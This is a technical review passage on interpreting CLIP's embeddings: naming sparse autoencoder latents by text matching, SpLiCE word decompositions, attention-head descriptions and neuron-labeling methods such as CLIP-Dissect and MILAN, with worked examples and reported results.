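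The generic word in the invented example behaves this way. Suppose a second latent has the direction (0, 0.20, 0.98), and the right word for it has the direction (0, 0.60, 0.80). The two latents have no meaning in common, but the generic word is again the nearest, with a similarity of 0.95 against 0.90 for the right word.

The class names that drew so many predictions in Sato and colleagues' experiment are related to hubs, though the researchers distinguish them from hubs in the usual sense. The larger a class name's bonus, the more often the classifier tended to choose it, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean identical orderings). If the same holds for latents, a word's overlap with the shared component should help predict how many latents it names.

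Counting the latents that share each name is an easy check, but a repeated name isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, Rao and colleagues' two "bridges" latents both responded to bridges. A repeated name is more suspicious if the top-activating images of its latents have nothing in common.

A program can also lower the score of any word that lies close to many vectors. Sato and colleagues tried a standard correction of this kind, and it roughly halved the accuracy lost to excessive shifting. Accuracy still fell as predictions became more concentrated in all ten datasets.

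### Missing words and compound ideas

When the right word is missing, the rule returns an associated one, as when "lisbon" replaced "bridges". Larger vocabularies have gaps too. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 30,000 latents on the last block of CLIP's image encoder and labeled the latents with class names from ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labeled images. They found strongly activating latents for clip art, computer-game renderings and US states, none of which the class names cover.

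Their labels come from the latents' top-activating images instead of the decoder directions, but part of their scoring would work with either. They subtract the score of an empty text from each label's score. This lowers every label's score equally, so it can't change which label wins, but it does provide a natural zero, which a fixed cutoff such as 0.42 lacks. If the best label's score is negative, the empty text fits better than that label.

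Dictionaries can also make finer distinctions than the vocabulary. Dreyer and colleagues studied 17,455 latents in one CLIP model, but the labels included only 5,363 different class names, so many latents had to share a name. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, matched one broad "beer bottle" latent in an ordinary SAE to five latents in a dictionary trained by their own method, which responded to narrower features, including bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Choosing names from a list of single words could easily label most of these "beer". Another latent fired on animals in close physical contact, such as nuzzling or huddling, whatever the species. "Animals" would leave out the contact, and "nuzzling" would describe only some of the images.

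Adding phrases to the vocabulary helps, but CLIP may not represent a phrase as a reader would. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that CLIP treats a text much like an unordered collection of words when comparing it with an image. If so, "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" would score almost the same against any latent. A phrase may also score well because one of its words fits, even if the whole phrase doesn't.

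Some latents may have no suitable phrase. Dreyer and colleagues measured how similar each latent's top-activating images were to one another, and most latents scored low. More strongly active latents tended to have more similar images, with a correlation of 0.75. Weakly active latents are therefore the most likely to receive a name that matches no specific concept.

### Ambiguous words and text inside images

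A word with two senses has only one text embedding, so the embedding of "crane" has to represent both the bird and the machine. A latent for construction cranes might be named "crane", and a reader could reasonably expect it to fire on birds. Or the embedding might lie too far from either sense to be the nearest one to the latent, which would then get a less accurate word that has only one meaning.

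Dreyer and colleagues searched for problems of this kind in CLIP's matching of images to ImageNet class names. For each class, they took about 200 images and estimated how much each latent contributed to the similarity between an image and the class name. They multiplied the latent's activation by the rate at which the similarity changes with that activation, which approximates how much the similarity would drop if the latent were switched off. The average and standard deviation over the 200 images describe the latent's normal contribution for that class.

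They then looked for images outside the class that still scored high for its name. If a latent's contribution to such an image was more than three standard deviations above normal, they flagged it and inspected it by hand. They found 232 cases of four kinds. For each kind, they measured how well CLIP separated true images of the class from the misleading ones, using AUC, the probability that a random true image scores higher than a random misleading one. The table shows how AUC changed when they used ImageNet's full class name, which often includes synonyms, and when they also averaged over templates such as "an image of a …".

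| Kind of failure | Cases | Change with full name | Change with full name and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with several senses | 76 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text inside the image | 21 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Dataset artifact | 57 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

These counts cover class names that attracted the wrong images, so they don't measure how many latents have wrong names. But the naming rule uses the same kind of text embeddings, so it is open to the same ambiguities. The improvement for words with several senses suggests that adding short explanations to the vocabulary could help, for example "crane, a machine for lifting loads". The templates helped little except with text inside images.

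Text inside images causes a different error, because CLIP learns to read as well as to recognize objects. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show a photograph of a cat that CLIP classifies as a goose when the word "Goose" is printed over it. They trained a dictionary on the separate attention heads of CLIP's image encoder, which gather information from across the image. Some latents fired on images of similar objects, such as Siamese cats. Others fired on images that had nothing in common except similar printed words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

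If printing "goose" on an image moves its embedding toward the text embedding of "goose", a latent that responds to the printed word could have a decoder direction close to that text embedding. The matching rule would then name the latent "goose" with a high alignment score, even though it might not fire on a photograph of a goose. This is a prediction about output latents. Liu and colleagues did not observe it, because their latents lie too deep inside CLIP for the matching rule to name them.

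Their way of finding such latents should carry over, however. They compute the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, which tends to be low when the images share only printed text. A low value could also mean that the latent is polysemantic, so someone would still need to look at the images or test the latent on pictures with the text removed.

Better wording did not help with the dataset artifacts, because in these cases the latent responds to something that often accompanies the class. Dreyer and colleagues give a medical example from a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. A classifier they built on its embeddings treated a latent for reddish color as evidence against melanoma. Artificially reddening the photographs lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. If this latent had been named after a feature of the harmless lesions that tend to appear with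 the color, a doctor reading the explanation would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### The encoder decides when a latent fires

Even a word that describes the decoder direction perfectly may not predict when the latent activates, because the encoder has its own weights. Choi and colleagues measured how much this matters using artificial data, for which they knew the true directions and activations. They generated each vector by adding about 60 directions from a set of 3,072, then trained several kinds of SAE on these vectors.

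A ReLU SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98 to the true ones, but its activations had an average correlation of only 0.83 with the true values. Choi and colleagues then kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder's output with activations calculated separately for each vector. This raised the correlation to 0.98 for the ReLU SAE, and from 0.86 to 0.95 for a top-k SAE. Much of the error therefore came from the encoder rather than the decoder directions.

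Sparse coding minimizes nearly the same loss as SAE training, but it solves for the activations separately for each embedding instead of using one set of encoder weights. This ties activation more closely to the decoder directions, although a latent's activation still depends on which other latents could help reconstruct the same embedding.

Sparse coding can't compensate for poor directions in a dictionary. When the artificial data had about 12,000 true directions, the ReLU SAE's directions had an average cosine of 0.37 to them, and recalculating the activations with sparse coding raised their correlation only from 0.16 to 0.17. The results for real CLIP embeddings could lie anywhere between these cases, because nobody knows their true directions.

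The decoder direction is a better guide to a latent's effect. Dreyer and colleagues switched off latents in order of importance and measured how quickly the image's similarity to its class name fell. Ranking latents by the cosine between their direction and the class name worked better than ranking them by activation. Multiplying the two worked about as well as a more elaborate estimate based on rates of change. A high alignment score is therefore useful evidence of what a latent does to CLIP's output once it is active, but its activation has to be measured separately.

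### Directions that change between training runs

SAE training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data can end with different dictionaries. If the directions change, the names can change too. Choi and colleagues trained several SAE designs three times each on a late layer of CLIP ViT-B/16. They matched latents across runs so that the paired directions were as similar as possible, then averaged the cosines between them. A value of 1 would mean that every run found the same directions.

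| Design | 3,072 latents, about 32 active | 12,288 latents, about 32 active | 12,288 latents, about 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Top-k | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka (a hierarchical SAE) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| ConSDL (Choi and colleagues' method) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Every design was less consistent across runs when the dictionary was larger. The hierarchical SAE was the least consistent in all three settings, although Zaigrajew and colleagues' related design produced more accepted names than ReLU SAEs with similar reconstruction. More matches to words therefore don't seem to guarantee that another run would find the same directions.

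ConSDL replaces the encoder with sparse coding throughout training. It also penalizes latents that are active together and have very similar directions. Without that penalty, the average cosine on CLIP in the last setting was even higher, at 0.85, but the dictionary had 5,564 near-duplicates instead of about one. Near-duplicates would receive the same name and make the dictionary look more orderly than it is.

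In the same setting, about 9,000 ConSDL latents had an average cosine above 0.7 with their counterparts in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for the ReLU SAE. One remedy is to train the dictionary several times and name only the latents that recur. This takes more computing time, and recurrence alone doesn't prove that a latent is real. In the artificial data, though, dictionaries that agreed across runs also tended to be closer to the true one (correlation 0.90).

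A latent can also behave much the same in every training run even though its direction changes. The latent for animals in close contact had counterparts in other runs with cosines of 0.75 and 0.79, and their top-activating images showed the same kind of scene. A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, which is easily enough to change the nearest word. A name based on the images might therefore stay the same after retraining when one based on the direction would change. Choi and colleagues worked on a layer before the shared space and didn't match latents to words, so how often the names change is still unknown.

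### What a high alignment score rules out

A high score shows that the vocabulary has a word near the latent's direction. That word may still be an inaccurate description, because an associated word such as "lisbon" can also lie close.

A high score also doesn't rule out the modality gap or a hub, because the shared component raises the score itself. In the invented example, the generic word scored 0.95. Comparing a word's score for one latent with its average over all latents would help, because a hub scores high for many of them. Words with two senses and latents that respond to printed text are harder to catch this way, because the word may be close to that latent's direction and few others.

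The score doesn't depend on the encoder. Replacing a latent's encoder weights with random numbers could make it fire on entirely different images, but its name and alignment score would stay the same. The score also comes from a single dictionary, so only another training run can show whether the direction would appear again.

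## What changes if the dictionary is built from words in the first place?

The vectors in a learned dictionary have to be named after training. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues started with the words instead. They filled a dictionary with CLIP's text embeddings of words and short phrases, then rebuilt each image's embedding from a few of them. Each vector's name is known from the start because the vector is the embedding of that word or phrase. But a word can still get weight in an image that doesn't show the thing it names.

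### From an image to a list of words

Bhalla and colleagues took their vocabulary from the captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. After filtering out explicit material, they removed near-duplicates until no two text embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped two-word phrases whose embedding was almost the average of the two words' embeddings. They then kept the 10,000 most frequent words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases, such as "birthday party". Most of their experiments used CLIP ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 entries, about one for every 29 vectors in the dictionary.

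Because of the modality gap, a sum of text vectors with positive weights can't easily reach an image's embedding. The researchers therefore centre images and words separately, then rescale the results to length 1. To see what centring removes from the images, they broke the average image down into words and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which mostly describe photographs in general.

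Write $z$ for the centred image embedding, $c_j$ for the centred vector of word $j$, and $w_j$ for its weight. SpLiCE looks for the weights that minimize

$$\Big\|z - \sum_j w_j c_j\Big\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

This is sparse coding with a fixed dictionary, and it has no encoder that could be inconsistent with the word vectors. In most experiments the researchers set λ so that each image got between 5 and 20 words.

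They rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. A negative weight can't be read as the word's opposite either, because CLIP doesn't place antonyms in opposite directions. The average cosine for 71 pairs of antonyms was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would have a cosine of −1. Putting "not" in front of a word changed its embedding even less, with an average cosine of 0.61 after centring.

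This is a standard statistics problem called the lasso, and the researchers mostly used an off-the-shelf solver. For large batches they wrote a faster one based on ADMM, a method that keeps two copies of the weights. It adjusts one copy to fit the embedding, shrinks the other toward zero while removing negative values, and repeats until the two match. Both solvers gave about the same results.

### One image, three vocabularies

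Suppose embeddings have two entries and a picture of a lemon has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The vocabulary contains only "yellow", at (1, 0), and "fruit", at (0, 1). With a penalty of 0.4 times the sum of the weights, the quantity to minimize is

$$(0.8 - w_1)^2 + (0.6 - w_2)^2 + 0.4\,(w_1 + w_2)$$

Setting the derivative for $w_1$ to zero gives $-2(0.8 - w_1) + 0.4 = 0$, so "yellow" gets a weight of 0.6. The same calculation gives "fruit" a weight of 0.4. Both weights are 0.2 lower than they would be without the penalty.

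The vocabulary could also include "lemon", at (0.8, 0.6). If only "lemon" has nonzero weight, the quantity becomes $(1 - w_3)^2 + 0.4\,w_3$, which is smallest at $w_3 = 0.8$. This leaves a remainder of (0.16, 0.12). Another word would get weight only if its dot product with this remainder were above 0.2, so the weights of "yellow" and "fruit" both drop to zero. If the vocabulary has "banana", at (0.6, 0.8), instead of "lemon", most of the weight goes to "banana".

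| Vocabulary | Weights | Minimum reached | Cosine between rebuilt vector and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow, fruit | yellow 0.60, fruit 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.998 |
| yellow, fruit, lemon | lemon 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.000 |
| yellow, fruit, banana | banana 0.63, yellow 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.999 |

The picture is the same in every row, so the description depends on which other words are available. A yellow picture can have a weight of zero for "yellow". Once "lemon" is on the list, someone who expects yellow images to activate "yellow" would be wrong about lemons. The description in the "banana" row is false, but its reconstruction is almost perfect, so checking the fit wouldn't reveal the mistake.

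### The assumptions behind it

Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions under which an image's embedding is a sum of a few word vectors:

1. Each image or text involves only a few concepts.
2. CLIP's embeddings depend on these concepts and on nothing else, such as lighting or the choice between synonyms.
3. The embedding is linear in the concepts, so that the contributions of separate concepts add up.
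4. The image encoder and the text encoder give the same vector for the same concepts.

Their proof also relies on a fifth, unlisted assumption that a concept's vector is the embedding of the word for it. This may be the most important assumption for naming. It fails if the word has two senses, or if CLIP links the word to things that often appear with the concept.

Even if all five hold, the proof only shows that a correct short list exists, and the solver may return a different list. For example, the lemon picture equals 0.8 "yellow" plus 0.6 "fruit", and it also equals "lemon" alone.

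Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold exactly, but they tested linearity. They placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and found the weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings that was closest to the embedding of the combined image. The best weights were between 0.42 and 0.48 on three image datasets, so the combined embedding was roughly an average of the two. But the weighted sum had a cosine of only about 0.76 with the true embedding, which leaves some 40% of its squared length unexplained. Joined captions did better, with a cosine of 0.88. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The image test also used two separate pictures, and properties of a single object, such as the yellowness and roundness of a lemon, may combine differently.

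### How much survives in a few words?

To measure what is lost, the researchers classified images by the nearest class name, using embeddings rebuilt from 20 to 35 words.

| Dataset | Original CLIP embedding | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

ImageNet was harder, because many of its classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser that one or two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. The source of the captions mattered little on the CIFAR-100 dataset, where 10,000 words from MSCOCO captions did almost exactly as well as 10,000 from LAION captions.

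Bhalla and colleagues also ran SpLiCE with 15,000 random vectors in place of the words. The words were much better for classification, but often no better than the random vectors at reconstructing the original embeddings. They conclude that CLIP also encodes information that has no meaning, and that SpLiCE drops this information while keeping the meaning.

That may be part of the explanation, but the classification test also favors words because it compares the rebuilt embedding with the text embeddings of class names, and a dictionary of text embeddings is well suited to preserving those similarities. If "bridge" is in the vocabulary and gets some weight, the rebuilt vector moves toward the class name "bridge". The control therefore shows that words are better than arbitrary directions at preserving the information CLIP uses to match images with text, but not that each word on the list fits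 the picture.

The limit on the number of words also matters. With 512 words per image, as many as the embedding has entries, SpLiCE recovered all of CLIP's accuracy on the three datasets tested, but a list that long can't serve as an explanation. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) confirms that a linear classifier can do well with irrelevant words. Its linear CBMs scored above 85% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, both with random strings of letters as concepts and with terms from Roman law. When a ReLU step was added to the part that computes the concept values, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. SpLiCE's weights aren't a linear function of the embedding either, which may be why random vectors hurt it.

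Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to check a vocabulary before training a classifier. For each image, they take the 100 most similar concepts and compute the entropy of their scores, which is low if a few concepts score much higher than the rest and would be 4.61 if all 100 scored the same. On the 100-class ImageNet, the average was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for a Roman law vocabulary and 4.57 for random strings. On bird photographs, though, attributes annotated by people averaged 4.31, not far below the Roman law vocabulary at 4.49. The check can detect a vocabulary unrelated to the images, but it doesn't assess individual words.

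Later researchers have been less willing to treat the lost part of the embedding as noise. Zaigrajew and colleagues report a cosine of 0.99 for their hierarchical SAE, but about a fifth of its latents are active, far more than SpLiCE's handful of words. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed vocabulary discards information whenever it doesn't match the concepts in the data. To tell real structure from noise, they rotate each embedding at random and check whether the collection as a whole has changed. It changed clearly for ImageNet pictures but not for white-noise pictures (p = 0.62 and 0.81 on two measures). So CLIP has preferred directions, but the test doesn't show whether they match words. Zhao and colleagues learn the directions from images and look for descriptions afterwards, which brings back the original naming problem.

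*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) directly tests whether a vocabulary is large enough by erasing every concept in it from the model's embeddings and counting how many predictions stay the same. If many do, the model must be relying on something the vocabulary lacks. SpLiCE chooses words by frequency, which did worse on this test than choosing them by how strongly they activate on the data.

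### Words for things that aren't there

Bhalla and colleagues give several examples of words that receive weight without describing what the picture shows. For ImageNet's kimono class, "doll" had the seventh-highest weight, although every picture showed a real person. They attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it was trained on. For the face-powder class, "benefit" ranked fifth because it is a cosmetics brand whose name appears in the images. For a street scene, the weighted words included the text on a sign.

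The curly-coated retriever is harder to judge. Its main concepts were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which the researchers consider a perfect description of a black retriever with a poodle's coat. Someone who already knows the breed will probably agree, but someone who had only the list might expect pictures of poodles. A word in SpLiCE can stand for a thing or for one of that thing's properties, and the weight doesn't indicate which.

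Some evidence supports the idea that the words describe what is in the images. In photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, the weights of "convertible" and "yellow" broadly followed the true share of convertibles and yellow cars in each year. For monarch butterflies, "lilac flowers" had a high weight, and nearly half of the validation pictures contained purple flowers. These checks use averages over many images, in which false alarms and misses can cancel out.

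Another experiment compared the words for each image with the words in captions written by people. The score was the distance between the worst-matched word in either list and its nearest counterpart in the other. Skipping the centring made the match worse, and so did allowing negative weights, which often fell on things absent from the picture. But the distances come from CLIP's own embeddings, so "doll" may count as close to "kimono" for the same reason that it got weight. In a user study with twenty correctly classified ImageNet pictures, people rated SpLiCE's words as more relevant than those from two earlier methods. None of these experiments measures how often a word names something that isn't in the picture.

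An older result suggests that the problem could be serious. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes a study that trained one classifier on the true concepts in each image and another on CLIP's similarity to each concept. When both were given the true concepts, the first was about 97% accurate, while the second had very low accuracy, in some cases near zero. The second classifier had learned to use CLIP's scores in ways that didn't correspond to what the concepts mean. Part of its low accuracy may come from the change of scale, since it was trained on similarities and then given zeros and ones. The study used raw similarities, and SpLiCE's weights might do better.

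The words are still useful for finding problems that a person can confirm. In CIFAR-100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing words for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". On inspection, at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed them partly undressed or in bikinis or underwear.

Editing the weights also works to some extent. Setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in photographs of celebrities cut CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while its accuracy on gender fell by only one point. On the Waterbirds dataset, removing "bamboo", "hiking" and the forest words raised a classifier's accuracy for water birds on land from 48% to 60%. Like the similar edit by Rao and colleagues, these edits are only a coarse test of the words. Researchers have since applied SpLiCE to other kinds of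 embedding, including embeddings of places on Earth in *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026). *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses SpLiCE to compare text embeddings before and after tuning, but doesn't test the effect of changing the weights.

### Describing attention heads with text

SpLiCE uses text to describe an image, while *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses text to describe parts of the image encoder. In the transformer versions of CLIP, the encoder adds up the outputs of its layers before the final projection. Each attention head therefore contributes directly to the embedding, and after projection this contribution lies in the space shared with text. The method leaves out a head's indirect effects through later layers.

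Most of the direct contribution comes from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in ViT-L/14. For each head, an algorithm called TextSpan chooses descriptions from a pool of 3,498 sentences, most of them written by ChatGPT:

1. Compute the head's contribution for many images.
2. Find the description along which these contributions vary the most, and add it to the list.
3. Subtract that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions.
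4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

The top descriptions for one head include "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", so it seems to deal with shapes. Other heads' lists contain colors, numbers or places. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's contribution that 60 descriptions can express, and replaced the rest with averages, ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.25% to 72.77%. At every list length, the ChatGPT sentences did better than common English words or random vectors. This control is more favorable to text than SpLiCE's, but both measure accuracy with class names, which gives text a built-in advantage.

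The descriptions don't show when a head is active. The method picks a sentence because the head's output varies along that sentence's direction, and images far below the average on it count as much as images far above. A person must also work out what the sentences in a list have in common, though *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) uses ChatGPT for this, with five hand-labeled heads as examples.

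The best evidence for the descriptions comes from another edit on Waterbirds. The researchers picked out the heads whose descriptions were about locations and replaced their contributions with averages. For ViT-L/14, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads instead raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so about ten points of the gain could come from removing heads of any kind. In the larger ViT-H/14, the edit raised worst-group accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%, and random removal didn't help.

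Some heads had no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right sentences, or that several heads may work together. The first two possibilities also apply when no name fits an SAE latent.

### Removing words that nobody can see

A list of frequent words contains many that don't describe anything visible, and CLIP seems to make little use of them. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) measured how much each of 1,000 words contributed to matching captions with images, and found that concrete words generally mattered more than abstract ones. Frequency didn't fully explain this, since many common but abstract words had little influence.

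*V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) filters out concepts that don't match images. Many concept bottleneck models (CBMs) get their concepts by asking a language model to describe each class, which for the passionflower produced "known for its sweet fragrance". *V2C-CBM* instead starts from common adjectives and nouns, combines them into phrases such as "red apple" and "made of white fur", and removes any that contain a class name. For each class, it picks the most similar pictures from 200,000 unlabeled ones, counts which concepts lie closest to these pictures and to cropped and rotated copies of them, and keeps the most frequent. The concepts for the passionflower are then "blue, purple", "symmetrical" and "purple center".

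The resulting classifier reached 84.1% on ImageNet with CLIP ViT-L/14, slightly above a linear probe at 83.9%. But the filter can only remove words that CLIP doesn't match with pictures. One class kept "hot bowl" and "hot dishes", although heat isn't directly visible. An associated word such as "lisbon" would probably pass the filter too, because it is close to many pictures of bridges in CLIP's embedding space.

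One of their experiments shows when the words affect the classifier. They trained it on pictures of food with three vocabularies: the full one, one without words that can describe food, and one with only those words.

| Vocabulary | One labeled picture per class | All labeled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 58.6% | 92.8% |
| Without food words | 29.7% | 86.3% |
| Only food words | 50.2% | 92.4% |

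With one picture per class, removing the food words halved the accuracy. With the full training set, a classifier with concepts unrelated to food still got 86.3% right, although its explanations would list words that don't describe the food.

### Do learned dictionaries contain the concepts people would choose?

A dictionary of words contains only what someone put into it. An SAE instead learns its own directions, and Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, test whether these include concepts supplied by people. They train CBMs on labeled concepts, which gives each human concept a direction in the vision model's embedding space. They then try to rebuild each one from the SAE's decoder directions, using only positive weights and as few latents as possible. This is the same regression as in SpLiCE, with a human concept in place of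 the image and latents in place of words. The "cone" in the title is the set of all vectors that a dictionary can build with positive weights.

The comparison uses several scores. Coverage is the share of the human directions' squared length that the latents can rebuild. R² measures how well a linear formula predicts the human concepts' activations from the latents' activations. For the F1 score, the researchers match each latent to the human concept whose activations it follows most closely, then check whether the 20 most active latents in an image are matched to its 20 most active concepts. Each of these three scores has a maximum of 1. As a control, the researchers include untrained SAEs with random weights.

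| Vision model and images | SAE | Coverage | R² | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | trained | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | untrained | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50, birds | trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, birds | untrained | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The untrained SAEs had much higher coverage, so judging a dictionary only by what it can rebuild would favor them. Their random directions spread over the whole space, so some positive combination of them comes close to almost any vector. This is also a likely reason random vectors rebuilt CLIP's embeddings as well as SpLiCE's words did.

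R² clearly separates the trained SAE from random latents on ImageNet but not on the birds, where even random latents reached 0.85. The F1 scores are low throughout. A trained SAE's activations contain much of the information about human concepts, but an image's most active latents rarely match its most active concepts one to one. Rocchi and colleagues didn't expect a complete match, because an SAE also learns many things nobody labeled, and they warn against treating the human concepts as ground truth.

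They also varied the design of the SAE. Letting more latents be active at once improved coverage, R² and F1, but individual decoder directions then matched the human ones less closely. Larger dictionaries also raised coverage and R² but weakened this match, and the best balance came from using about twice as many latents as the embedding has dimensions. The SAE that captures the most human concepts may therefore have individual latents that are harder to name.

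## Can a latent be named from the images that activate it?

Anyone who can run a vision model on a collection of images can record which ones activate a latent most, then look for words that describe what those images have in common. This works for any layer of any vision model, whereas text matching needs directions in CLIP's shared space, which most vision models don't have. The activations also depend on the latent's encoder weights, which text matching doesn't use.

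### Naming neurons before SAEs

Researchers first developed these methods for a vision model's own neurons, and most of them carry over to latents with little change. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) traces them back to Network Dissection, a 2017 method. Network Dissection used images in which people had labeled the pixels belonging to each concept, so it could find only those concepts. For each neuron, it found the image regions with the top 0.5% of activations and measured their overlap with each concept's pixels. It could name the neuron after a concept if the overlap was above 4%.

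Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list with free text. Their method, MILAN, represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with a mask marking the regions where it is active. Write $E$ for these marked regions and $d$ for a possible description. MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

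$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these regions with $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ regardless of the neuron. Subtracting the second term lowers the score of descriptions that would suit almost anything. The researchers set λ to 0.2.

In an invented example, people would describe a neuron's images as "water" with probability 0.10 and as "splashes of water" with probability 0.05. A plain captioning model would output "water". But people use "water" for 5% of all neurons and "splashes of water" for only 0.1%. With the second term, which penalizes common descriptions, "splashes of water" scores higher, at −1.61 compared with −1.70 for "water".

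To estimate these probabilities, Hernandez and colleagues trained two models on descriptions written by people. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven networks and showed each neuron's images to three people, which gave 60,000 descriptions. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, points out that relying on human-written descriptions limits MILAN on tasks unlike those in its training data.

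On networks left out of training, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for similarity in meaning to descriptions written by people, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 for captioning without the second term and 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. The researchers call these results a sanity check, not direct evidence of reliability. MILAN mislabeled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it sometimes described the surroundings instead of the marked region. Its description of a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

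### CLIP as a judge

Oikarinen and Weng avoided collecting descriptions by using CLIP to compare images with words. The model under study doesn't have to be CLIP. Their method, CLIP-Dissect, has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to compute the similarity of every image in a collection to every word in a vocabulary.
2. Run the model under study on the same images and record each neuron's activation, averaged over the image.
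3. Give each neuron the word whose similarities best match its activations.

An obvious way to measure the match is the cosine between the two lists of numbers, but this worked poorly. Oikarinen and Weng think it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Their best measure scores a word $t$ as

$$\sum_i \log\Big(1 + \pi_i\,\big(p(t \mid x_i) - 1\big)\Big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

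The weight $\pi_i$ is the probability that image $x_i$ belongs to the neuron's strongly activating images. The probability $p(t \mid x_i)$ that word $t$ fits the image is computed from the CLIP similarities. An image adds nothing to the sum if its weight is 0 and $\log p(t \mid x_i)$ if its weight is 1. The last term penalizes generic words, as in MILAN.

The table gives an invented example with three images.

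| Image | Weight | Probability of "bridge" | Probability of "arch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone arch bridge | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Church doorway | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Cat | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the two words are equally common, "arch" scores higher, at −1.05 against −1.11 for "bridge". "Bridge" would have scored higher on the strongest image alone, but the doorway image changes the result even though it activates the neuron less.

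Names for neurons in a classifier's last layer can be checked objectively, because each neuron stands for a known class. In a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of the 267 neurons whose class was in the list of concepts. Network Dissection did so for 44%, even though it had the pixel labels. These neurons are probably easier to name than hidden ones, since training tied each of them to a named category. When Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 randomly chosen neurons, the description was a good match for 65.5% of them on average.

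CLIP-Dissect took only four minutes to name all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50, and researchers still compare newer methods with it. But it can only choose names from a given vocabulary, and it repeats CLIP's errors, such as treating a printed word like the object it names.

### Captioning the top-activating images

General-purpose multimodal models can describe images in free text without special training, so they can take the place of MILAN's describer. The usual procedure is as follows:

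1. Run the vision model and the SAE on a large collection of images and record the latent's activation on every patch.
2. Combine these into one value per image, usually by averaging, and pick the 5 or 10 images with the highest values.
3. Mark the active patches, either by hiding the rest of the image (a mask) or by coloring the active patches (an overlay).
4. Give the images to a multimodal model and ask for one description of what they share.
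5. Test the description on images that the model hasn't seen.

Averaging a latent's activation over patches affects which images the model gets. Suppose each image has 256 patches. In one image, the latent has an activation of 8 on 4 patches and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.125. In another, it has an activation of 1 on 64 patches and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.25. The second image ranks higher, although the latent's maximum activation is eight times as high in the first. A latent for small objects may therefore be named from images where something large activates it weakly.

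*Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large-scale use of this approach. The SAE had 131,072 latents and was trained on a layer of the multimodal model LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A larger model, LLaVA 72B, described each latent from five images, with every inactive patch blacked out.

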